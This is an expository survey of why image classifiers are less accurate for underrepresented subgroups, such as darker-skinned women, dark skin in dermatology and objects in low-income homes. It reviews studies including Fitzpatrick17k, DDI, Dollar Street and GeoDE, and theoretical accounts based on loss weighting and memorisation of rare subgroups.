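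The remaining possible explanation was facial features. The researchers used a method that finds the smallest part of an image sufficient to produce the same label. For women, it picked out lips, eyes and cheeks, often with makeup. They suggested that a network trained mainly on women of European descent, many of them celebrities, may not recognise the same features in women of African descent. This is plausible, but the method shows which features one small network used, and the researchers didn't test whether changing those features would remove the gap. They had initially hoped to build a classifier that ignored skin tone and therefore needed less diverse training data, but they ended up recommending more diverse data, covering occupation, culture and economic status as well as ethnicity.

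*Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020, all affiliated with Amazon) used artificial faces. An image generator turns a list of numbers into a realistic face, and the researchers worked out how to adjust those numbers to change skin tone, hair length or gender. They generated 1,000 sets of eight faces, with one face for each combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. Changing one feature sometimes changed others, so paid annotators rated every face for skin tone, hair, age, makeup and other features. After the researchers removed unrealistic and ambiguous images and all children and teenagers, 5,335 faces remained.

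They trained two networks of the same design, one on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and the other on FairFace, which its creators had balanced by race, gender and age. On a copy of the parliament portraits, both networks made the most errors on darker-skinned women, as the commercial products had. On the artificial faces, changing the skin tone had no consistent effect, but error rates were higher for women with short hair, whatever their skin tone. In a regression that included all the rated features, errors depended on gender, hair length, facial hair, makeup and age, while skin tone had a negligible effect.

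Balakrishnan and colleagues think the two test sets disagree because almost no lighter-skinned women in the parliament portraits have short hair. A classifier that is less accurate on short-haired women will then appear less accurate on darker-skinned women. They propose adding training images of short-haired women and long-haired men of all races. This explanation still attributes the errors to a scarce subgroup, but one defined by hair length rather than skin tone. The FairFace result fits this explanation, since balancing a training set by race did not remove the gap on the portraits.

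The generator that made the artificial faces was trained on photographs that overrepresented white people, so its darker-skinned faces may not show the full range of African face shapes. It also tended to add earrings when it turned a darker-skinned man into a woman. The annotators hadn't recorded earrings, and a classifier could use them to identify the face as a woman's, which would hide errors on darker-skinned women.

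The two studies disagree about hair, but both could be partly right. Among women with long hair in the IBM data, accuracy was still 7.5 points lower for those with darker skin. Face shape could explain that difference, but neither team varied it separately from the other features. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) found the lowest accuracy for Black women with every network it tested and also suggests face shape as a cause. Skewed training data made the differences larger, which suggests that underrepresentation adds to a gap that also has other causes.

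Newer data also link accuracy gaps to hairstyle. In November 2025, Sony AI released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), with 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. The participants consented to this use and reported their own pronouns, ancestry and age. The images are also labelled for features such as hairstyle, skin colour and lighting, so researchers can compare several explanations for a gap on the same people. Sony's researchers found that some models were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns and traced this to greater variety in their hairstyles, which means a dataset with equal numbers of women and men can still cover women less well.

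### Skin diseases in Fitzpatrick17k

Disease labels add a complication because some conditions are more common on some skin tones and look different from one tone to another. In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology*, Groh, Harris and colleagues (2021) added skin-type labels to 16,577 photographs of 114 conditions from two online atlases. The resulting dataset, Fitzpatrick17k, has 3.6 times as many images of types 1 and 2 as of types 5 and 6. Types 5 and 6 make up about 9% of the malignant images, and 25 of the conditions have no images of type 6.

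The researchers retrained the last layers of a network, already trained on everyday photographs, to classify skin conditions. They used images of rare conditions more often in training, which balanced the conditions but not the skin types within each one. The network's accuracy on a random fifth of the images was 20.2%, compared with 0.9% for guessing. The researchers also trained it on only two skin types at a time and tested it on the other four.

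| Skin type | Images (approx.) | Accuracy, random test set | Trained on types 1–2 only | Trained on types 3–4 only | Trained on types 5–6 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,950 | 15.8% | | 10.0% | 4.4% |
| 2 | 4,800 | 16.9% | | 13.0% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 3,300 | 22.2% | 15.9% | | 9.1% |
| 4 | 2,800 | 24.1% | 14.2% | | 12.9% |
| 5 | 1,530 | 28.9% | 10.1% | 21.1% | |
| 6 | 640 | 15.5% | 9.0% | 12.1% | |

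The random test is evidence against a simple link between scarcity and accuracy. Type 5 had about a third as many images as type 2, yet its accuracy was 12 points higher. Type 6, the rarest, had the lowest accuracy, but accuracy was almost as low for type 1, which had more than four times as many images. Groh and colleagues tried three other ways of choosing test images from the full range of skin types and found no consistent pattern.

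Removing skin types from the training data had a clearer effect. The network trained on types 1 and 2 was most accurate on type 3 and least accurate on type 6. Compared with the random test, its accuracy was 28% lower in relative terms for type 3 and 65% lower for type 5. Some of this loss comes from having fewer training images, but that would not explain why type 5 lost so much more than type 3. The other two networks were also more accurate on skin types close to those in their training images.

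Some of the difference could come from which diseases the atlases show on each skin type. If a condition appears mainly on dark skin in the atlases, leaving out the darker skin types removes most of its images, so the network trains on fewer images of that class as well as of the subgroup. Comparing skin types within each condition would be a cleaner test, but the 640 images of type 6 are spread over 89 conditions, an average of about seven each, so most conditions have too few.

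The collection's quality also limits what these results can show. A dermatologist who checked 504 of the photographs judged 3.4% to be mislabelled and only 69% to be clearly diagnostic of the condition. The skin-type labels are even less reliable. On 312 images that a dermatologist had also labelled, the annotators chose the same type for 25% to 59% of images, depending on the type, though they were usually within one. Such errors mix neighbouring skin types, which would usually make real differences in accuracy between them look smaller. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a 2026 review, notes that the Fitzpatrick scale was never meant as a general scale of skin tone and that researchers have questioned its use in fairness tests.

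Fitzpatrick17k also contains many near-duplicate images. *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (2024) compared every pair of images for similarity. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) removed the near-duplicates, which left 11,394 of the 16,577 images. In the subset with detailed clinical labels, this removed 23% of the images of skin types 1 and 2 but 43% of those of types 5 and 6 (from 424 to 242). Dark skin therefore has even less coverage in that subset than the original image counts suggest.

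These duplicates weaken the evidence from the random test, because the network may have been tested on copies of photographs it was trained on. This would raise accuracy most for the skin types with the most duplicates, and might help explain why type 5 did so well. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because type 5 also had the highest accuracy when the researchers trained on the smaller atlas and tested on the larger one, where copies within a single atlas could not have helped.

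### Diverse Dermatology Images

*Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (Daneshjou et al., 2022) introduced Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a smaller test set with more reliable labels. DDI has 656 photographs of skin lesions, and a biopsy confirmed whether each lesion was malignant or benign. Of these, 208 show skin types 1 and 2, 241 show types 3 and 4, and 207 show types 5 and 6. The researchers deliberately collected more images at the two ends of the scale, so dark skin is far more common in DDI than in most dermatology data sets.

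Existing classifiers did much worse on DDI than in their original tests, especially on dark skin and uncommon diseases. According to *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021), an earlier short version of the study, differences between hospitals are a less likely reason for the overall drop because one classifier, DeepDerm, was trained on images from the same sites as DDI. The researchers kept each classifier's original decision threshold, as a company selling the classifier would.

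They then fine-tuned existing classifiers (continued training them) on DDI images, which closed the performance gap between light and dark skin. This result is some of the most direct evidence that the right training images can help, and it weakens the idea that disease is simply harder to see in photographs of dark skin. But besides differing in skin tone, the new images had biopsy-confirmed labels and more uncommon diseases, and they came from the same collection as the test images. An experiment that added the same number of DDI images of light skin would help separate these effects.

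Dermatologists also did worse on dark skin and uncommon diseases. They label many of the images used for training, so networks may learn from less accurate labels for dark skin as well as fewer images, much as with undrained collapsed lungs.

The mix of diseases may matter more than skin tone. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) finds only a small effect of skin tone on DDI and puts more weight on differences between the diseases in the test and training data. It cites Rikhye and colleagues, who reached a similar conclusion about a commercial remote-diagnosis system. In the International Skin Imaging Collaboration's 2019 challenge, the best algorithm's balanced accuracy was 82.0% on a familiar benchmark but 58.8% on images closer to clinical practice. According to *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 review, diagnoses missing from the training data were particularly difficult.

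Even if disease mix is the main cause of the accuracy gap between skin tones, scarcity within a class could still explain it, because a rare tumour is an underrepresented subgroup when the only labels are "malignant" and "benign". Adding images of common tumours on dark skin might therefore leave much of the gap, just as adding photographs of long-haired Black women might do little to improve accuracy for short-haired Black women.

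### Recent dermatology and vision-language models

More recent studies still find the gap, although it is moderate on average. A December 2025 meta-analysis, *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, found that AUC was 0.07 lower for darker skin and attributed this to imbalanced training data. Pooling studies gives a better estimate of the gap, but the studies that found it mostly compared patients who also differed in their diseases and in how doctors photographed them. Dark skin is still scarce in the main public collections, according to the 2026 paper *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions*.

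Some newer systems are vision-language models, which can answer written questions about a photograph. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) tested several on Fitzpatrick17k images of the ten most common conditions, leaving out poor-quality images and those without a skin-type label. Two medical models, MedGemma 1.5 and LLaVA-Med, had their lowest scores on type 6, at 28.1% and 9.8%. SkinGPT-R1, the skin-disease model that the paper introduces, had a much higher score on its own worst group.

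All the models scored poorly on DDI, which the researchers attribute to how difficult the images are. A small accuracy gap between skin tones does little for patients if the model scores poorly on all of them. The type 6 scores on Fitzpatrick17k are also hard to interpret, because the full collection has only about 640 such images, including duplicates, and the test used just ten of the collection's 114 conditions.

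## How does recognition of everyday objects vary by country and income?

Image classifiers recognise household objects less often in poor homes than in rich ones, and less often in Africa than in Europe or the United States. In one test, networks trained on ImageNet had the right label among their top five guesses for 57% of photographs from the richest quarter of homes, but only 18% of those from the poorest quarter. The web photographs that developers train on come mostly from North America and Europe. Training on photographs from poorer homes narrows the gap. Some of the gap comes from the test labels, because a photograph labelled "refrigerator" may show a clay pot.

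### One class, many forms

A stove can be an electric hob, a single gas burner, a clay hearth or a heap of burning charcoal, and each of these is a subgroup of the class "stove". Income and country strongly affect which kind a household has, so a classifier that has learned only some kinds will misclassify stoves from some households more often than those from others.

In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) gave five commercial services a photograph of soap from a home in Nepal with an income of $288 a month. All five labelled it as food, such as "cheese", "bread" or "burger". For soap in a British home with an income of $1,890 a month, the services returned labels such as "sink", "faucet" and "bathroom accessory", and one returned "soap dispenser". The sink probably helped the services label the British photograph, but it is a spurious feature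 that homes without a bathroom lack. DeVries and colleagues make a similar point about toothbrushes photographed outside bathrooms.

Image collections from the web favour some forms of an object over others, partly because of language. Dataset builders usually searched sites such as Flickr for photographs tagged with English words, so they missed photographs tagged in other languages. When DeVries and colleagues searched Flickr for "wedding" and "spices" in Hindi, the photographs looked clearly different from those found with the English words.

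Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) point out in *GeoDE* that people tend to upload exciting or unusual pictures and have little reason to upload mundane ones. People are therefore unlikely to upload a picture of a worn stove, and the stoves in ImageNet do look less used than those in the photographs they later commissioned.

### The geography of ImageNet and Open Images

In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) used web data and accompanying text to estimate the country of origin of images in two public collections. They could do this for about 2 million of the 9 million images in Open Images and a smaller proportion of the 14 million in ImageNet. Of the images they could locate, about 45% in ImageNet and 32% in Open Images came from the United States. In each collection, about 1% came from China and 2% from India. Newer collections are also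 skewed. In *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026), Basu, Bahl and colleagues traced 48% of a sample from three of them to the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada.

If a class of 1,000 photographs had the same country proportions as ImageNet, about 450 would come from the United States and 21 from India. A country's share is only a rough guide to a subgroup's share within the class, because many Indian homes have gas burners and some Americans cook over charcoal. Neither Shankar and colleagues nor the later auditors counted the charcoal stoves in ImageNet, or any similar subgroup.

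Shankar and colleagues then tested two existing networks of the same design, one trained on each collection. They asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find web images that matched a label and showed a community they identified with. Both networks gave "bridegroom" a much lower likelihood on the groom images these people found than on the standard test images, and the ImageNet network often labelled them "chain mail". In a second set of images, from 15 countries, grooms in Ethiopia and Pakistan tended to get lower scores than those in the United States. Some other classes had similar scores across countries.

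The evidence is mixed on whether unfamiliar wedding clothes are the cause. A method that marks the parts of an image that most affect a label highlighted the groom's face in every case the researchers checked. The study also reports likelihoods instead of accuracy, so it doesn't show how often the networks were wrong. It may understate the problem, because the researchers found their test images with tools that partly rely on image classifiers, and those tools could have missed the hardest images.

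### Commercial services and household income

DeVries and colleagues compared households as well as countries, using photographs from Dollar Street, a project in which the Swedish foundation Gapminder documents homes at different income levels. In February 2019 they ran 20,455 photographs of 117 classes through services from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM, and through one network trained on public images. The services could return any word, so annotators judged whether any of the first five labels matched the Dollar Street label.

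Accuracy was about 10 points lower for homes with incomes below $50 a month than for homes with incomes above $3,500. It was about 15 points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. All six systems showed the same pattern. To separate income from country, the researchers looked at the 2,221 photographs from India alone, and accuracy still tended to rise with income. The annotators all lived in the United States and may have misjudged some unfamiliar objects. However, they saw each photograph, and the researchers thought the effect was very small.

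### The Dollar Street dataset

*The Dollar Street Dataset* (Gaviria Rojas, Diamos and colleagues, 2022) released a larger version of the collection for training and testing classifiers. It has 38,479 photographs from 404 homes in 63 countries, with monthly incomes from $27 to $19,671. Photographers spent up to a day in each home and covered up to 289 topics, including toothbrushes, toilets and stoves. The income figure is an estimate of what each adult in the home consumes, including food the family grows, adjusted for local prices.

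The researchers matched 96 topics to ImageNet classes, which left 21,536 photographs. They tested seven kinds of network trained on ImageNet and measured top-5 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the right label was among the five with the highest scores. Average accuracy was 18.0% in the poorest quarter, 34.1% in the second, 44.7% in the third and 57.4% in the richest. Every network did better in each richer quarter.

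This 39-point gap is about four times as large as the one DeVries and colleagues found, although the photographs come from the same project and the earlier study compared more extreme incomes. The studies tested different networks, and the commercial services may have been trained on more varied images. The scoring here was also stricter, because a network had to give the one ImageNet class that the researchers had matched to the topic, whereas in the earlier study people decided whether a label fitted.

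Some of those matches suit rich homes better than poor ones. *Dollar Street Dataset NeurIPS 2022 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Submission Supplementary Materials* (2022) matches "soap for hands and body" to "soap dispenser", "washing clothes/cleaning" to "washing machine", and "source of heat" to "space heater". A network is therefore marked wrong on a photo of a bar of soap unless it predicts "soap dispenser", and on a photo of a basin of laundry unless it predicts "washing machine".

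Gaviria Rojas and colleagues then fine-tuned a network on Dollar Street itself, with different families in the training and test sets. Its top-5 accuracy was about 75% in every income quarter, so the gap disappeared. They also fine-tuned on one quarter at a time, in tests described in the supplementary materials. Training on the poorest quarter made the network most accurate there and steadily less accurate as income rose. Training on the richest quarter had the opposite effect. Photographs from poor homes are therefore not inherently harder to classify, at least with these labels.

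Fine-tuning both exposed the network to more kinds of stove and trained it to label a basin of laundry a "washing machine", so the experiment cannot separate the effect of better coverage from that of familiarity with the labels. Dollar Street also has many photographs of relatively few homes, as *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022) points out, so it covers each country and income level less thoroughly than the number of images suggests.

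### GeoDE

Ramaswamy and colleagues paid more than 4,500 workers, recruited through the company Appen, to take photographs that would be comparable across regions. The workers supplied 61,940 photographs of 40 classes, with roughly a sixth each from Africa, Central and South America, Europe, East Asia, Southeast Asia and West Asia. The instructions asked for new photographs of a single well-lit, unobstructed object that filled at least 25% of the image. Appen's staff checked every photograph, and each one cost $1.08.

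The researchers tested CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images and which can classify an image given only the names of the classes. Its accuracy was 85.8% on images from Europe and 78.7% on images from Africa. A classifier trained on ImageNet photographs of the same objects scored 69.9% and 62.7%. Both models had a gap of about 7 percentage points.

Some classes varied much more. CLIP recognised over 88% of fences in Europe but about 60% in Africa and Southeast Asia, and 95% of stoves in the Americas but 67% in East Asia. To see how much variation chance could produce, the researchers repeatedly divided the images of each class into six random groups. In 31 of the 40 classes, at least one region's accuracy fell outside the range covering 95% of the random results. This remained true for 21 classes under a stricter test that allows for making 40 comparisons. The cause is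 not always clear. For example, stoves with one or two burners came mainly from Africa and Southeast Asia, so they don't readily explain the low accuracy for stoves in East Asia.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also varied the training images. They replaced some of a set of 38,353 ImageNet photographs with GeoDE photographs from a single region, keeping the total and the balance of classes the same. Accuracy rose on test photographs from that region and, by a smaller proportion, on those from Europe. The gain in Europe probably arose because workers took the GeoDE training and test photographs under the same instructions. The extra gain in the region itself suggests that a scarcity of its images had caused some of the errors, although Europe had less room to improve because its accuracy was higher at the start. Accuracy was still rising when the regional photographs ran out.

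When photographs from all six regions made up 78% of the training set, the accuracy gap between Europe and Africa fell from 7.2 points to 3.3. Average accuracy on 13 Dollar Street classes also rose from 60% to 69%, so the benefit extended to photographs taken in a different way.

### What differs in the photographs?

Photographs from poor homes might also be darker or more cluttered, or have unusual backgrounds. To find out, Gustafson, Richards and colleagues had annotators compare each of about 14,000 Dollar Street photographs with three typical photographs of its class (*Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, 2023). The annotators marked which of 16 factors set each photograph apart, including texture, shape, background, lighting and occlusion (something blocking the view of the object).

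Most factors, including background, were about equally common at every income level. Texture was the exception. Annotators marked it on 10.2% of photographs from low-income homes but only 2.0% of those from high-income homes. The researchers then calculated an error ratio for each factor:

error ratio = [P(factor | error) − P(factor)] / P(factor)

CLIP's top-5 accuracy was 25.7 percentage points lower for low-income homes than for high-income ones. An error ratio of 0 means that a factor is as common among misclassified photographs as among all photographs, and a ratio of 1 means it is twice as common. In low-income homes, texture had the highest error ratio, at 1.7, and occlusion and dark lighting were also strongly associated with errors. In high-income homes, errors were most strongly associated with objects that appeared small. Background was associated with errors for a few classes,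 with ratios of 1.2 for showers and 1.1 for bathrooms in Africa.

Texture alone cannot explain most of the income gap. Annotators marked texture as a difference on 10.2% of low-income photographs, so correcting every error on those photographs would raise accuracy by at most 10.2 points, well short of the 25.7-point gap. They may have overlooked texture where another difference was more obvious, which would make this limit too low. The associations are also harder to interpret because most of the typical photographs used for comparison were ones that a network had classified correctly with the highest confidence. The annotators were in effect recording how each image differed from images that are easy for networks to classify.

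Gustafson and colleagues also found that the number of training images per class correlated only weakly with accuracy on that class, below 0.25 in each network they checked. This is evidence against a shortage of images in the whole class as the cause of low accuracy, but it does not test the effect of imbalance within a class.

A network trained to rely less on texture had a top-5 accuracy of 29.3% on the low-income photographs marked for texture, compared with 25.2% for a standard network. It still got most of these photographs wrong, but it did better without training on any photographs from Dollar Street, so part of the problem lies in how networks learn from the images they already have.

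### Are the labels partly to blame?

Dollar Street's photographers tagged objects by their function. If a family cleans its teeth with its fingers, a photograph of a hand may carry the tag "toothbrush". DeVries and colleagues noticed that "refrigerator" could refer to the pots and pans in which a poor household keeps things cool. A classifier that labels these photographs "hand" and "pot" is wrong by the dataset's standard, though few people would say so. Because such substitutes are more common in poor homes, the tags could produce an accuracy gap between income groups even for a classifier that could recognize every object.

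The annotators in Gustafson and colleagues' study disagreed with the label on 2,476 photographs, or 18.1%. The researchers then asked people in several countries about these photographs. People from the region where a photograph was taken rejected its label 49.1% of the time, about as often as people from elsewhere (46.8%). The researchers concluded that regional differences in the meaning of words were not an important source of variation. The labels with the highest rejection rates, from 79% to 88%, were toilet paper, refrigerators and toothbrushes, all objects for which some households use substitutes.

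In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) relabelled Dollar Street by function. They used the language model GPT-4o to describe the function of the object in each of 270 topics, so that "bed" became an "object that provides a place to sleep". They used other models to name the object in each photograph, such as a straw mat, and corrected 1,458 of the names by hand. On average across topics, 38.25% of photographs showed an object that did not match the topic. This is about twice the rate at which Gustafson and colleagues' annotators disagreed with labels. However, GPT-4o judged the matches and may have rejected some that a person would accept.

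The researchers then used CLIP to search for photographs of each topic, once by the topic's name and once by its function. For each search, they ranked the whole collection by how well each image matched the text. If a topic had N photographs, recall was the fraction of the top N results that belonged to it. Searching by function instead of by name reduced the gap in recall between richer and poorer homes by a median of 6 points per topic. With SigLIP 2, a newer Google model of the same general type, the median reduction was 11 points.

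The model and the photographs stayed the same, so the change in wording must account for these reductions. But overall recall fell along with the gap, so recall for richer homes must have fallen, which accounts for some of the narrowing. Given a description of what a dishwasher does, for example, CLIP retrieved cooking utensils. Text that combined the name and the function worked better, with much higher recall for poorer homes and slightly lower recall for richer ones.

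Scarcity could still cause much of the remaining gap. Nwatu and colleagues searched the class names of seven image datasets for the 100 least common objects they had identified in Dollar Street. Of these objects, 34 had no class in any of the datasets, including the clay stove and the charcoal stove. A dataset can still contain images of objects it has no class for. Dollar Street itself has classes for only 5 of the 100, although all of them came from its photographs. ImageNet may likewise contain charcoal stoves under the label "stove", but its list of classes cannot show how many.

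### Why do models score higher on GeoDE than on Dollar Street?

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, found that a model trained on 100 billion images with text misclassified 4.8% of the photographs in GeoDE and 47.4% of those in Dollar Street. Because the same model was tested on both datasets, the difference must come from the test sets.

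| | Dollar Street | GeoDE |
|---|---|---|
| Who took the photographs | Professionals and volunteers visiting 404 homes | More than 4,500 paid workers |
| What they show | Everyday life in the home | One clear, well-lit object per photograph |
| Labels | 289 topics, tagged by function | 40 types of object |
| Main comparison | Household income | World region |
| Error rate of the same model | 47.4% | 4.8% |

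GeoDE's instructions exclude several conditions that Gustafson and colleagues linked to errors, such as dark lighting, occlusion and small objects. GeoDE probably also includes few of the poorest homes, because the workers who took its photos needed a phone and Appen's app, whereas some homes in Dollar Street have no internet access.

The labels in GeoDE and Dollar Street differ just as much. GeoDE's workers knew which object they had to photograph, and its classes overlap little. Wang and colleagues scored models on Dollar Street by matching 96 topics to ImageNet classes, as Gaviria Rojas and colleagues had done. *No Filter* (2024) notes that these labels are not mutually exclusive. For instance, a photograph of a meal could reasonably be labelled "plate" or "dining table", but a model is marked wrong if it chooses the one that doesn't match the assigned label. The comparison does not show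 how much of the difference comes from the labels and how much from the photographs.

*DataComp* (2023), a study of training data for such models, also found a smaller gap between groups on GeoDE than on Dollar Street. The income gap may still be large in the places GeoDE covers, because a region's average combines rich and poor homes and can hide a gap between them, just as a class average can hide a weak subgroup. Dollar Street allows researchers to compare incomes, and newer models have not clearly closed the gap there. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports little or no benefit by income level over its predecessor, and *STAMP* (2026) finds larger gains for high-income homes.

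Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how well classifiers trained on GeoDE work on Dollar Street, and the reverse, using 13 classes that both collections contain. A classifier needed 3,000 GeoDE photographs to do as well on Dollar Street as one trained on 250 Dollar Street photographs. In the other direction, a classifier trained on all 4,788 Dollar Street photographs did worse on GeoDE than one trained on 250 GeoDE photographs. The researchers infer that a GeoDE photograph is more useful for training. But in both directions, 250 photographs from the tested collection were at least as useful as thousands from the other, so the number of images in a class is a poor measure of its coverage.

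A clear definition can also exclude the subgroup that most needs testing. GeoDE had too few photographs of stoves until the researchers told workers that a stove was any electric, gas or induction cooking surface, which excludes wood and charcoal stoves. When they replaced most of their ImageNet training images with GeoDE photographs, accuracy on Dollar Street's stoves fell from 89% to 85%, though average accuracy rose. The narrow definition may explain the drop, but accuracy also fell for dustbins and medicine.

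## Why would scarcity inside a class cause errors?

A rare subgroup has little weight in the average loss that training minimises, and it gives the network few images to learn from. If most of the class shares a spurious feature, the network can also rely on that feature and memorise the few images that lack it. Each explanation has a mathematical model behind it, and they imply different remedies. For instance, copying the rare images should reduce errors caused by low weight but not errors caused by too few images. Low weight, the simplest explanation, cannot account for the errors of networks that classify all their training images correctly.

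### Low weight in the average loss

During training, a loss measures how wrong the network is on an image. It is large when the correct label gets a low score. Average-loss training minimises the mean loss over all training images, which is also a weighted sum over the subgroups:

average loss = p₁ × L₁ + p₂ × L₂ + … + pₖ × Lₖ

Here L is the mean loss on a subgroup and p is the subgroup's share of all the training images. A subgroup that makes up 5% of one of two equal classes has a p of 0.025. If a change to the network lowers the mean loss on this subgroup by 1 but raises the mean loss on all other images by more than about 0.026, the overall mean loss goes up, and training moves away from the change.

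A rare subgroup's small weight in the average loss matters only when one network cannot do well on every subgroup. If it can, lowering the rare subgroup's loss also lowers the average, however small the subgroup's share p of the training data.

In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022) construct a simple case of such a conflict. Each "image" is a pair of numbers, x₁ and x₂. Each of the two classes, +1 and −1, has a common subgroup and a rare one, and the rare one makes up a fraction α of its class. Each subgroup forms a round cluster whose standard deviation is also α. The classifier computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and assigns a point to class +1 if the result is positive, so its boundary is a straight line. The last two columns give the distance from each cluster's centre to the boundary for very small α, with a minus sign if the centre is on the wrong side.

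| Subgroup | Centre | Boundary from average loss | Boundary from worst-subgroup loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class +1, common | (4, 4) | 5.66 | 2.91 |
| Class +1, rare | (−4, 2) | −1.41 | 2.91 |
| Class −1, common | (−4, −4) | 5.66 | 2.91 |
| Class −1, rare | (4, −2) | −1.41 | 2.91 |

When α is small, the common subgroups determine almost all of the average loss. That loss is lowest when the boundary is as far as possible from their centres, which makes the two weights equal. The centre of the rare subgroup in class +1 then gets a score proportional to −4 + 2, which is negative, so the classifier puts it in the wrong class. The cluster also shrinks as α does, so hardly any of its points fall on the correct side.

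Sohoni and colleagues prove that worst-group accuracy in this case is O(α), meaning at most a constant times α, so it falls to zero as the rare subgroups become rarer. If training instead minimises the loss on whichever subgroup has the highest loss, the weights settle at a ratio of −1 to 4. All four centres are then equally far from the boundary, and worst-group accuracy is 1 − O(α), which approaches 100% as α shrinks.

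The proof assumes a limit on the size of the weights, and this limit determines how rare a subgroup must be before the classifier gets it wrong. If we treat each cluster as a single point and limit the length of the weight vector, √(w₁² + w₂²), to 0.5, the classifier misclassifies the rare subgroups when their share is below about 5%. This threshold drops to about 0.4% with a limit of 1 and about 0.002% with a limit of 2, because larger weights bring the loss on the common subgroups close to zero, so most of the remaining loss comes from the rare ones.

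The example does not separate the effect of scarcity from that of a spurious feature. The sign of x₂ alone gives the correct class for all four centres. The sign of x₁ matches the class in the common subgroups but not in the rare ones, so x₁ is a spurious feature, like the extractor hood in photographs of stoves. At α = 0.5, the sign of x₁ would be unrelated to the class.

### Imbalance and inherent hardness

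Sohoni and colleagues distinguish two causes of accuracy gaps, dataset imbalance and inherent hardness. They define inherent hardness as the lowest worst-group error that any classifier of a given type could reach, regardless of training method or amount of data. A subgroup is inherently hard if its images overlap with those of another class, as images of faint fractures might with those of healthy bone. Developers can then improve worst-group accuracy only by using a more flexible type of classifier or by collecting images that contain more information. If the cause is imbalance, they need only the subgroup labels, which they can use to minimise the loss on the worst subgroup.

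We can test this by training with the true subgroup labels and seeing whether the gap closes. The paper's method, GEORGE, estimates these labels when nobody has recorded them. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair and only 6% of the blond people were men, training with the true labels raised worst-group accuracy from 40.3% to 89.3%, so by this test imbalance caused most of the gap. In a set of handwritten digits from which the researchers had removed 95% of the eights, worst-group accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%.

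The result was different for photographs of skin lesions from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration. About half of the benign images contain a coloured patch, which makes them easy to classify. With average-loss training, the AUC was 0.957 overall, 0.922 without the patched images, and 0.875 for benign lesions that had needed a biopsy to diagnose. Training with the true subgroup labels narrowed the gap only by lowering the overall AUC to 0.933. The other two scores were 0.923 and 0.875.

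The two difficult subgroups made up roughly half and a quarter of the benign images, so neither was rare. They were plausibly just harder to classify, especially as clinicians had also needed a biopsy for the hardest cases. But the test cannot establish this, because worst-group training has little effect on a network that already fits all its training images, and it adds no new images of the weak subgroup. A subgroup may be recognisable in principle and have plenty of weight in the loss, but still have too few images for a network to learn what it looks like.

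### Too few images to learn from

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, models a class as a mixture of many subgroups, a few of them common and most of them rare. All images in a subgroup have the same label. For the clearest results, Feldman also assumes that the labels of other subgroups do not help predict that label. A classifier can then only guess the label of a subgroup that is absent from its training data.

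Feldman's main numerical example uses a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common subgroup is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 training images, we would expect about 4,400 images of the most common subgroup, about one of the subgroup ranked 4,400th, and less than one of each of the remaining 45,600 or so. Together, those remaining subgroups would still make up about 21% of the test images.

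About 17% of the training images in this example are the only one from their subgroup. Since no other image helps to predict the label, the classifier can get such an image right only by memorising it. Feldman defines a memorisation score for each training image:

memorisation = P(correct on the image after training with it) − P(correct on the image after training without it)

If a network classifies an image correctly in 95% of training runs that include it and 10% of runs that leave it out, the image's score is 0.85. A typical image has a score near zero because the network would classify it correctly even when trained without it.

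To find the cost of not memorising, Feldman calculates how common a subgroup is likely to be, given that exactly one of n training images came from it:

τ₁ = E[f² × (1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[f × (1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here f is the frequency of a subgroup, and E is the average over subgroups. The expression f × (1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹ is proportional to the probability of seeing a subgroup exactly once, so τ₁ is the average frequency of the subgroups seen once. A classifier that gets its only image from a subgroup wrong will also get that subgroup's test images wrong. Feldman proves that, on average,

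test error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × number of single images the classifier gets wrong

In the Zipf example, τ₁ is about 0.47/50,000, and about 8,500 subgroups have only one training image. These subgroups therefore supply about 8% of the test images. With ten equally common classes, a classifier that guesses on those test images is wrong nine times out of ten, which adds about 7 percentage points of error. The lowest achievable error is about 15%, all of it from subgroups that do not appear in the training set.

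Memorising an image from one of the rarest subgroups in the example has almost no benefit, because such a subgroup has a frequency of only 0.09/50,000. But it is impossible to tell from a single image whether its subgroup is one of these or one that is ten times as common. A classifier that ignored every image that was the only one from its subgroup would therefore miss the useful ones too. If no subgroups had a frequency near 1/n, ignoring these images would barely reduce accuracy, so the theory depends on the data having a long tail. Feldman cites an analysis of the SUN image collection that found such a tail in the ways that people and buses are visible in photographs.

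Photographs rarely repeat exactly, so Feldman extends the theorem to cases where fitting one image affects predictions on others in its subgroup. The added error from not fitting an image is then multiplied by a factor measuring this effect's strength. Feldman proves that the effect is strong for some linear classifiers when subgroups are distinct enough, and expects neural networks to behave similarly.

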